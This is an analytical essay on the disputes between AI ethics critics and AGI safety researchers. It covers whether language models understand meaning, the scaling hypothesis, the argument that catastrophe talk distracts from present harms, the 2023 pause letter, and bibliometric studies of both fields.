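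Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out that people can talk about the mathematician Peano without having met him, even if everything they believe about him is false. They can do this because they got the name from a community that uses it for Peano. A model trained on that community's writing might inherit the reference in the same way. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) answers that a speaker borrows a reference only by intending to use the word as others do, and Mandelkern and Linzen have not shown that a model intends anything. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument wouldn't satisfy Bender and Koller in any case, because the octopus might refer to coconuts and still have no idea what A wants.

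*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that whether larger models can gain understanding depends on which theory of meaning one holds. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

The newest defence of the sceptics is a theorem. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, consider a listener who has only an utterance and must pick the intended meaning from a finite set. The probability *p* of picking correctly obeys

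$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log_2(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)}$$

*H*(*M* | *U*) is the listener's uncertainty about the meaning, in bits, after receiving the utterance, |*M*| is the number of possible meanings, and *H*<sub>2</sub>(*p*) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. Suppose a Mandarin speaker leaves out a pronoun and the sentence is equally likely to be about any of five people. The remaining uncertainty is 2.32 bits, and *p* cannot be higher than 20%. More training text doesn't help, because the information isn't in the sentence.

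The theorem is sound but less damaging to language models than it looks. It would equally limit a person who received only the sentence. Cheng and Cotterell also include the earlier conversation in the context their listener lacks, but a chatbot normally has it.

### From meaning to misdirected research

In 2021 the Stochastic Parrots paper used this argument to criticize how researchers spent their time. Bender and colleagues sampled papers published since 2018 at three leading language conferences and found that about 26% cited BERT. Much of this work measured how well such models did on tests of understanding, or built harder tests once models had beaten the old ones. If the models only manipulate form, a high score means the test is flawed. Bender and colleagues asked whether the field had been "led down the garden path", when it could have worked on methods that capture meaning or on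 smaller, well-documented datasets in more languages.

This goes further than the 2020 paper, in which Bender and Koller allowed that language models might be important components of a system that understands. They also exempted from their argument models further trained on reading-comprehension questions, because that data contains more than form. The 2021 paper states flatly that no understanding takes place when such models do these tasks. It supports this partly with experiments on BERT-era systems, whose scores collapsed when researchers removed accidental clues from the tests. Those experiments were good evidence about BERT, but they couldn't show what a much larger model would do.

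Other researchers also mixed up the two kinds of claim. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) criticises papers that cite Bender and Koller as having found a defect in current models, and then propose a new training technique to fix it. If Bender and Koller's argument is right, no technique for training on text alone could help.

It is hard to say what evidence would count in favour of understanding. Michael recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles that were supposed to require common sense. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered that the challenge would turn out not to be the test they had thought it was. She was right, since researchers later found clues in the puzzles that made them easier than intended. But if someone gives this answer whenever a system passes, no test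 can show them that a system understands.

Bender and Koller came close to doing so with translation. They considered programs that learn to translate by training on separate texts in two languages, with no matched sentences. They wrote that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that accurate translation may not require understanding. That position is consistent, but if a program can translate perfectly without understanding anything, then a lack of understanding is no reason for a laboratory to expect its next model to translate badly, or to do anything else badly.

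### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), took the opposite view after reading the GPT-3 paper. The hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train larger versions on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it eventually becomes the easiest way to do well on that data.

To explain why predicting text should lead to understanding, Gwern follows a model's error as it learns, using rough figures in bits per character.

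| What the model has learned | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How often letters and spaces occur | 5 |
| Which words exist | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | Under 3 |
| Sentences that begin to make sense | 2 |
| Passages that sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| What people achieve at the same task | 0.7 |

Models learn the easy patterns first, as Leo Gao also argued, and later gains in prediction are tiny. A model that always gets "he" and "she" right gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. The remaining mistakes include predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer, or treating a character who died ten sentences ago as alive. Correcting them takes something like knowledge of the world, so on this view the last small improvements in prediction matter most.

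Arithmetic shows how a network could go from memorising to understanding. At first it does best by memorising sums, because this takes less capacity than a general method. But the web contains too many sums to memorise, so with enough data and training, learning to add becomes the simplest way to predict them all.

Gwern admits that this argument had never convinced him, because the approach might have required more text than exists or impossibly large models. GPT-3 changed his mind because it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do, and because the benefits of size showed no sign of running out. He thought models 100 to 1,000 times larger were affordable.

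He also meant the essay as a warning, mostly to complacent experts. They had not predicted GPT-3, he wrote, and could not explain where intelligence comes from or which achievement should alarm them. He argued that their reassurances about AI risk were worthless because they would give the same ones whether the scaling hypothesis was true or false. He compared them to a 1940 magazine article that told readers not to worry about the atomic bomb.

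But the same essay promotes scaling about as well as anything written that year. It describes OpenAI's strategy as a bet on an important secret and says OpenAI's competitors lack only the courage of their convictions, so a reader at one of those competitors could have taken it as advice.

### Scientists who doubted scaling

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubted that size would fix GPT-2's problems. In August 2020 they devised 157 tests of common sense for GPT-3 and reported the results in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. OpenAI would not give them access, so a colleague ran the tests. Marcus and Davis (2020) concluded that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit", and that GPT-3 was still unreliable, with a shaky grasp of cause and effect.

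This was fair criticism of GPT-3 but a weaker guide to the future, because lists of failures went out of date quickly. GPT-3 did well when others tested it on Marcus's earlier examples of GPT-2's mistakes. In a 2022 newsletter, Marcus argued more generally that scale alone would not lead to AGI. Data or computing power might run out, or some important tasks might not improve with scale. He supported the last point with a test of implied meaning. People know that "I wore gloves" means no in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?", but the best model got only 80.6% of such questions right, and size made little difference for most models.

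Yann LeCun doubted that language models could gain understanding from text alone. In October 2020 he wrote on Facebook that scaling up language models to reach intelligence was like building high-altitude aeroplanes to go to the moon. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when you push the table. He said no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text.

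Some of the AGI safety researchers' own readers also doubted scaling. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions why the next affordable increase in size should make a model noticeably more intelligent. This was a good question in 2021, because such an improvement had happened only once, between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that was the enthusiasts' main reason to expect another.

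### The predictions that could be checked

Whether a model understands depends on how understanding is defined, but several of these people also predicted what models would or wouldn't do. The table includes two forecasts from Gwern's follow-up essay, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022).

| Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No pure language model can do sums like three plus five (Bender and Koller, 2020) | Wrong within weeks |
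| No model will learn from text that an object moves with the table under it (LeCun, 2022) | Wrong; chatbots answer this easily |
| Scale alone won't reach AGI (Marcus, 2022) | Untested, because laboratories added other methods |
| Models much larger than GPT-3 will keep improving (Gwern, 2020) | Right |
| GPT-3 is unlikely to start an arms race (Gwern, 2020) | Wrong |
| Big companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public powerful models (Gwern, 2022) | Wrong after ChatGPT |
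| Automated theorem proving may be close to a sudden improvement (Gwern, 2022) | Right |

The first prediction's failure is the clearest evidence here, because the original GPT-3 was trained only to predict text. Gwern predicted what models would be able to do well, but predicted how companies would behave poorly. He later called his forecast about publicity his most important mistake.

### What the systems of 2026 can do

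*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a test of the same name, made up of very hard questions from many academic fields. The best model at the time scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. It had access to tools, so the rise doesn't come from better models alone.

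When a model solves a problem nobody had solved, a sceptic can't suspect that the answer leaked into its training data, as they can with an exam. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central problems of mathematical analysis, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, followed the next day, and OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

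Someone defending the octopus argument could reply that a proof is the ideal task for an octopus, because Lean checks symbols against rules regardless of what they refer to. Bender and Koller can't easily use this defence, because in their appendix they treat arithmetic as an external world that a model must interpret language into, and give this as the reason a pure language model would fail at sums.

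A better reply is that none of these systems is a pure language model. After learning to predict text, they go through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The reward can come from people's judgements, or from a program that checks whether a calculation is correct or code works. The systems can also reason at length before answering, search the web and run programs. A model that writes a Java program, runs it and sees the result is getting what Bender and Koller said was missing from the Java on GitHub. They had written that a learner might acquire meaning from text combined with other data, which is why Cheng and Cotterell call the sceptics prescient in some respects.

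So the proof and the exam scores don't refute the claim that text alone can't teach meaning. They also don't confirm the pure form of Gwern's hypothesis or show that Marcus was wrong to think scale wouldn't be enough. In 2025 Marcus argued that models that use ordinary programs to do calculations vindicate his long-standing advice to combine neural networks with symbolic methods.

The early evidence on how much scale contributed supports Michael's point about toeholds. The instruction-following models that OpenAI released in 2022 had learned from hundreds of billions of tokens of text and only tens of thousands of examples written or ranked by people. If so little feedback could turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, the predictor had probably already learned most of what it needed. Developers have used far more reinforcement learning since then, so the same inference is much less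 safe for the systems of 2026.

In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well its models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, before any reinforcement learning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

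The trend is evidence against the view that prediction would stop improving. But it beats the scaling laws, which suggests that something besides size improved, such as the training methods or the data. Lower loss on one company's code also doesn't show what a model has learned about the world.

Of the critics' charges, the claim that research was misdirected has held up worst. Laboratories built systems that translate, program and prove theorems by adding to large language models, not by starting again. Bender and Koller's milder suggestion, that language models might be components of something more capable, has held up much better. A critic could still argue that equal investment in other methods would have achieved more, but nobody made that investment, so there is no way to tell.

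### How the critics answer now

Bender still makes this argument. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who left Google's Ethical AI team and became research director at Gebru's institute, call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". They think readers supply the meaning, as A did with the octopus's messages. They regard "artificial intelligence" as a sales term that covers many unrelated kinds of automation. They would rather ask what a particular system automates, how it has been tested for that use, and who gains or loses from it.

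High exam scores don't answer those questions. Bender and Hanna, with Deborah Raji and others, had already argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no finite set of test questions can measure general ability. Their objection is reasonable for an exam said to measure general ability, but it has less force against a proof of an open problem, which is valuable in itself and not as a measure of some other ability.

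LeCun has also kept his view. He left Meta, Facebook's parent company, at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds models that learn about the physical world from video and other sensory data. His example about the table failed, but his broader claim that text is a poor source of physical knowledge doesn't depend on it.

Several of the critics' other objections, including those about undocumented data, energy use, privacy and concentrated power, never depended on models being weak. Arguably, better models make two of their concerns more serious: fluent text that no one is responsible for, and systems that imitate people.

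One of the main arguments in *The AI Con* does depend on performance. Bender and Hanna expect employers to use AI as an excuse to replace people with something cheaper and worse, in fields such as health care, teaching and journalism. Whether the replacement is worse is a factual question whose answer varies by job, and an answer from 2025 may already be out of date. If the replacement is just as good, the workers still lose their jobs, but the critics then need an argument about who should share the gains.

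## Do present harms and future catastrophe compete for attention?

Critical AI researchers also object to AGI safety researchers' talk of extinction, which they say draws attention, money and law away from people whom AI is already harming. This objection doesn't depend on how capable language models turn out to be, and it is older than GPT-2. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

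### The distraction charge

As Roytburg and Miller explain the argument, researchers, funders and the public have limited time and money, so whatever they spend on unlikely disasters they can't spend on harms happening now. Most of those harms fall on marginalised people, who must wait for justice until someone has dealt with a danger that may never arrive.

Limited attention doesn't explain why extinction would get more than its share. One possible reason is that extinction makes a good story. A scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books such as Bostrom's make AGI very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk. Another possible reason is that the story suits the industry. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* argued that the spectre of an all-powerful machine encourages investment in technology companies and weakens the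 case for regulating them. The philosopher Huw Price attacks their editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, makes the most recent version of the charge. It examines the safety policies that leading developers publish, of which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was an early example. Most of these policies call for action when a model could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or could escape human control. Few call for action when a model treats Black users worse in housing or hiring. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions, Nvidia's policy and Cohere's.

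So the charge contains at least three claims, about public concern, money and rules, and someone could be right about one and wrong about the others.

### Two replies that don't fit together well

The usual reply is that people can care about both. Price adds that anyone who regulates AI will have to deal with both kinds of risk, so ignoring either would make the job harder.

The other reply, unlike the first, is that present harms and extinction do compete for attention, and that extinction should take priority because more is at stake. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro understandably quote this as evidence for the charge. If attention is limited and extinction always outweighs everything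 else, bias and surveillance will never take priority.

Price defends the point about stakes more carefully, arguing that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about frozen seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure per 100,000 launches, while engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests that rate as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that might kill everyone.

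A sceptic could object that this reasoning would rule out almost anything if the imagined disaster were big enough. Price answers that the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction.

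Price's principle is a good reason not to laugh at the risk. It is less useful for deciding how to divide a budget, which also depends on what the money would achieve. A funder could accept the 5% and still think a grant for auditing hiring software would do more good, if nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. A critical researcher who thinks the true figure is close to zero probably won't change their mind because of a survey of people who build AI.

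### Proposals for a truce, 2018–2021

Several researchers tried to resolve this question before it became a public dispute. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and thought they were arguing with the wrong people. He proposed instead dividing people into those who develop AI out of intellectual curiosity and those who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists who cared about society would then be on the same side.

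Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that it was a mistake to treat the two as disconnected, and that researchers working on one had good reasons to take the other seriously. One reason was path dependence, meaning that decisions made now can limit later ones. For example, a government that never learns to inspect a hiring program will have no experienced inspectors when it needs to examine something more dangerous. Critch made a similar argument for fairness research nearly two years later.

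The following year, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to the words "near-term" and "long-term" themselves, because people were using them for four separate questions:

- whether the research concerns today's systems or much more advanced ones
- whether it concerns immediate effects or long-lasting ones
- how certain and well understood those effects are
- how extreme they are

The answer to one question doesn't determine the answers to the others. For example, a study of whether recommendation algorithms are slowly eroding trust in elections concerns existing technology, but also lasting, uncertain and possibly enormous effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted researchers to say where their work stood on each question. They hoped this would help researchers find collaborators and neglected topics that the two labels obscured.

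Stix and Maas (2021) made the last and most practical proposal in *Bridging the gap*. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from law, where judges with incompatible philosophies can still agree on a verdict. They suggested that the two groups could cooperate on selected policies without agreeing on why the policies were good. For example, a rule that makes companies disclose their training data might appeal to one person because it exposes stereotypes and to another because it shows whether the data includes information about making pathogens.

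This seems the most promising of the four because nobody has to change their mind. It also has the clearest limit, since it works where one policy serves both sides but doesn't help decide who gets the next grant. The proposals also came largely from people close to the side focused on catastrophe. Baum works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and ÓhÉigeartaigh directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Critical researchers who suspected that extinction already got too much attention had less reason to want a truce.

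Scaling was a natural issue for critical AI researchers and AGI safety researchers to agree on in 2021. Bender and colleagues wanted the field to back off from ever larger models, and some AGI safety researchers wanted progress to slow down, but the two groups did not campaign together.

### The pause letter of March 2023

Two years later, in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), AGI safety advocates did publicly ask laboratories to stop training larger models. Its first note cites the Stochastic Parrots paper as evidence that AI poses profound risks, alongside Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and Weidinger and colleagues' survey of harms.

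The institute wanted a pause of at least six months that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't agree. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to check. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on generated content, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. More than 31,000 people signed the letter.

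Much of the letter might have pleased the critical researchers. It describes a "dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", and two of its four opening questions are about propaganda and lost jobs. The critics responded mostly to the other two, which are about nonhuman minds that might replace people and about losing control of civilisation.

Bender reacted on Twitter almost at once. According to Fortune (2023), she thought the letter added to the hype it claimed to warn about. In another tweet, quoted by VentureBeat, she wrote that "the risks and harms have never been about 'too powerful AI'" but about concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the information and natural ecosystems. Her paper had asked whether language models could be too big, which is a different question from whether AI is too powerful. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right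 now is a privilege that some of us don't have", and that it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4.

On 31 March the paper's authors published a joint reply through Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought fearmongering overshadowed these. They blamed longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm. They listed three harms that they said the letter did not address:

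- companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that enrich a few firms
- synthetic media spreads, repeating old prejudices and polluting the supply of information
- power collects in a few people's hands

They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", arguing that describing software as a mind leads people to trust its output and to hold it responsible for what its makers did. They wanted laws requiring companies to document their training data and model designs, and holding companies accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted to give a say to people affected by AI, such as migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering a model's output.

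The letter mentioned propaganda and called for liability, so it was too harsh to say that it addressed none of these harms. But it left out data workers and artists, and its remark about "unelected tech leaders" barely addressed concentrated power. The authors had a good case that their paper was an odd source to cite for a warning about digital minds.

The critics never said that a pause would be wrong. They wrote that the race towards ever larger experiments was not a fixed path on which people could only choose how fast to run, which is close to a reason for pausing. The letter opposed training more strongly than the Stochastic Parrots paper, which had not asked for a halt. The critics could have welcomed the demand and rejected the reasons for it, as Stix and Maas had suggested, but they chose to dispute the reasons.

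The Future of Life Institute answered its critics the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It acknowledged that discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, harm to workers and environmental damage were deeply concerning, and wrote that these and the larger risks "are not mutually exclusive challenges". It pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI.

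Not everyone who signed fitted the critics' description. According to CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*, ÓhÉigeartaigh signed four years after co-writing the case against dividing the field. Gary Marcus, who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI, also signed. He didn't agree with everything in the letter but said he hadn't let the perfect be the enemy of the good. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute also published a letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation, proposing three US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

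Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who was friendly towards existential worries but sceptical of them, feared that the quarrel would mostly help the companies. *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical A.I. principles* (Wallach, 2023) describes how the American senator Chris Murphy tweeted that something was coming and that nobody was ready. Researchers piled on, telling him that he didn't understand the technology and was worrying about the wrong things. Murphy concluded that one of the researchers wanted to keep people like him out of the conversation. Wallach thought both sides had a point, and that businesses could dismiss ethics more easily while its defenders were fighting each other.

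### Do stories about extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Bristow and colleagues suggested that the two sides test their disputed claims where they could. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested claims about public concern.

They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a service that supplies paid survey participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing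 wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction charge is true of readers, the existential headlines should lower the ratings for immediate harms. The table shows how those headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. Results in bold remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

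| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the charge, and it narrowly missed significance after correction. The drop didn't reappear in the third, larger experiment. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm. Participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

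This is decent evidence against one version of the charge, but Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said in a survey after reading five headlines, which can't show what years of such coverage would do. A person can also raise every rating at once, while a legislator with one afternoon for a hearing has to choose. Most people's exposure to news starts with an editor deciding what to print, which the experiment couldn't test because the researchers chose the headlines. If a newspaper drops an article about a biased welfare system to make room for one about extinction, its readers never see the first article.

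Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, people worried about extinction have a self-interested reason to talk about present harms, and extinction warnings probably aren't doing the damage that critics fear among the public.

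### Three counts of papers

Roytburg and Miller, Silva and Oduro, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, all compared papers on AI safety with papers on AI ethics, but they used different collections and asked different questions.

| Study | Papers | Where they came from | How the researchers sorted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442, selected from 102,329 | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Keywords, then a language model |
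| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,555 (1,775 ethics, 1,780 safety) | Two ethics conferences since 2018; safety papers from earlier collections, laboratories and individual researchers | By source; a language model then scored how each paper treated the other field |
| Silva | 69,290, including 6,408 on safety or ethics | 10 conferences, 2020–2025 | A language model reading titles and abstracts |

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% expected by chance. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields, and Roytburg and Miller concluded that the exchange depends on very few people. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled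 the field labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from a divide between the fields.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how ethics and safety papers treat each other's field. They had a language model score each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two. By their measure, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Of the rest, 72 put the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing their disagreements, 59 tried to connect the fields, and 32 (26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers) attacked the other side's position. Three quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mentioned the other field.

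So the two groups mostly ignore each other in formal research, despite their public fight. But the study has no comparison for its 95.4% figure. A paper on making image classifiers robust has no particular reason to discuss fairness, and the same might be true of any two neighbouring fields. The scores are also less precise than the decimal implies, because the researchers' own ratings agreed only moderately at first. The better agreement they report came after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their judgements.

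The two fields shared problems, including opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. About three quarters of the 163 papers that engaged with the debate discussed what safety tests can establish. Among those that tried to connect the fields or attacked the other side, roughly a third discussed a system's values. Some used safety methods, such as training a model on people's preferences, to work out whose values it should follow. Others expressed doubt that anyone could combine conflicting values into a single target.

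Silva and Oduro provide the most direct evidence on the distraction charge. They counted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the papers accepted by the ten conferences, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The sharpest rise was between 2023 and 2024. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, but safety papers outnumbered them for the first time.

Safety papers grew much faster than ethics papers, but ethics did not shrink. Ethics papers almost quadrupled while the conferences nearly tripled in size, so the share of ethics papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. In 2020, the year of GPT-3 and the draft of Stochastic Parrots, ethics papers outnumbered safety papers by more than nine to one. At least at these conferences, AGI safety researchers published too little to crowd out ethics research.

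It is also unclear how much of the growth was in work on extinction risk. Interpretability, attacking models to find weaknesses, and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers are mainly about controlling AI, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risk. Silva and Oduro found this surprising because researchers in the field justify their work by the risk of catastrophe.

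Their stronger evidence concerns what safety researchers leave out. Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. This is partly because they defined most work on social bias as ethics. But they also found ethics papers showing that toxic-language filters and alignment training, both of which safety researchers use, can harm speakers of African American English. A safety researcher who never reads those papers may make a model worse for those speakers, whether or not safety research has taken anything from ethics.

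None of these counts can settle whether safety research has drawn attention, money and lawmaking away from ethics, because they measure only what researchers published. They leave out most newspaper coverage, grant decisions and parliamentary debates, and only Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include preprints. They also can't show how much ethics research there would have been if safety had stayed small. Ethics research might have grown faster, or general alarm about AI might have helped both fields. To find out, someone would have to trace which funders moved grants from one field to the other, and which researchers changed subjects and why. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't examine funding, though they suspect it may be a main cause of the hostility.

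The claim that focusing on catastrophe weakens rules on present harms is also unproven. Some company policies ignore discrimination, but nobody has shown that those companies would have addressed it if they had focused less on catastrophe. One law can address both concerns, as the European Union's AI Act does by covering hiring software and the largest general-purpose models.

### Whether Gebru's opposition counts

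An exchange below Ellen's 2025 post shows why an alliance against scaling was hard to form, even between people who wanted to discuss it politely. A commenter argued that people object strongly to faster AI progress only if they think practical safety work at the leading laboratories is nearly hopeless. Ellen answered that people with very different views, including Yudkowsky, Gebru and Ellen, had given up on that work. The commenter replied that Gebru didn't really count, because she thinks AI poses no existential risk.

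Ellen had expected this answer. Ellen argued that if people could agree not to build what Gebru and her colleagues consider unsafe for society, they would also greatly reduce the risk of extinction. In Ellen's view, the safety community should have insisted that companies give each model a limited purpose and test it for that purpose, as engineers do with other critical products.

The commenter and Ellen were answering different questions. The commenter wanted to know whether safety work at the laboratories can prevent extinction, and the opinion of someone who expects no extinction is poor evidence about that. Ellen wanted to know who would help stop the building of larger models, and Gebru's reasons hardly matter to that question. Gebru and her Stochastic Parrots co-authors had made the commenter's mistake in reverse, if it was a mistake, in 2023, when they treated the motives behind the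 pause letter as more important than the pause.

But separating the two questions wouldn't have made the commenter Gebru's ally in stopping larger models, whatever her reasons for wanting to stop them. The commenter accepted the hardware-overhang argument and thought it was better that GPT-3 and GPT-4 arrived early. The commenter also saw attacks on the leading laboratories as breaking a truce between alignment researchers who favour practical work on current models and those who favour theory.

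## Would restraint by safety researchers have slowed scaling?

Ellen and the commenter both assumed that GPT-3 arrived early, but disagreed about whether that was good. How early it arrived depends on who else would have built such a model, and when.

Suppose that the AGI safety researchers at OpenAI had refused to make GPT-1 larger in 2018. When someone would have trained models as capable as GPT-2 and then GPT-3 depends on which safety researchers refused. If only Amodei's group had, Geoffrey Irving would still have taken the case for large language models to DeepMind, but he would not have done so if every safety researcher had refused.

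### Who would have done the work at OpenAI

If OpenAI's safety researchers had declined to work on scaling, their most likely replacements would have been their colleagues Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, who already wanted larger models. The two would probably have produced something like GPT-2 anyway, perhaps some months later.

It is less certain that GPT-3 would have been built at the same scale without safety researchers, because Amodei insisted on using 10,000 chips at once. But by Hao's account, his colleagues needed little persuading. Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about Transformers, the co-founder Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt he could.

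A short delay could still have mattered a great deal, because OpenAI might have lost Microsoft's investment. Hao reports that in early 2019 Bill Gates was the last important holdout against the deal. He wanted a system that could digest books and answer questions about them, and didn't care much about OpenAI's robotic hand or video-game player. That April a few researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which impressed him just enough for the deal to go ahead. Ellen argues that without this demonstration OpenAI might never have got the computers for GPT-3. That is plausible, though Microsoft's other leaders already favoured the deal and might have made it anyway.

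Christiano guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models put him among the hundred people who sped up AI most between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten, and that it brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He added this estimate to his account of the work some time after a reader had credited human feedback with a much larger effect. The reader estimated that the success of ChatGPT, which relied on human feedback, had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that if every such event (Google's decisions, Microsoft's investment, the release of GPT-3) gets that much credit, the effects add up to far more acceleration than actually took place.

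His objection applies to Ellen's argument too. Several people and companies were each necessary for scaling to happen as it did, but removing any one of them would not necessarily have delayed it by years.

### Evidence for a long delay

Google had the Transformer, the chips and the staff, but it didn't build GPT-3 first. In 2020 Gwern attributed this to its researchers' beliefs. He thought Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea. In his view, DeepMind expected to reach AGI by working out the brain's abilities one module at a time, and it had secure funding from Google, so it was in no hurry. He thought OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind that way and had more reason to gamble on scaling.

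Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study of nine models resembling GPT-3, supports much of this. It concludes that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power they needed, but were held back because they didn't know how useful such a model would be or how predictably models would improve with size.

Google's chatbot Meena, announced in January 2020, is another example. Training it took about a third as much computation as GPT-3 later would. Google was already willing to use computation on that scale, but used it on a small model with only 2.6 billion parameters.

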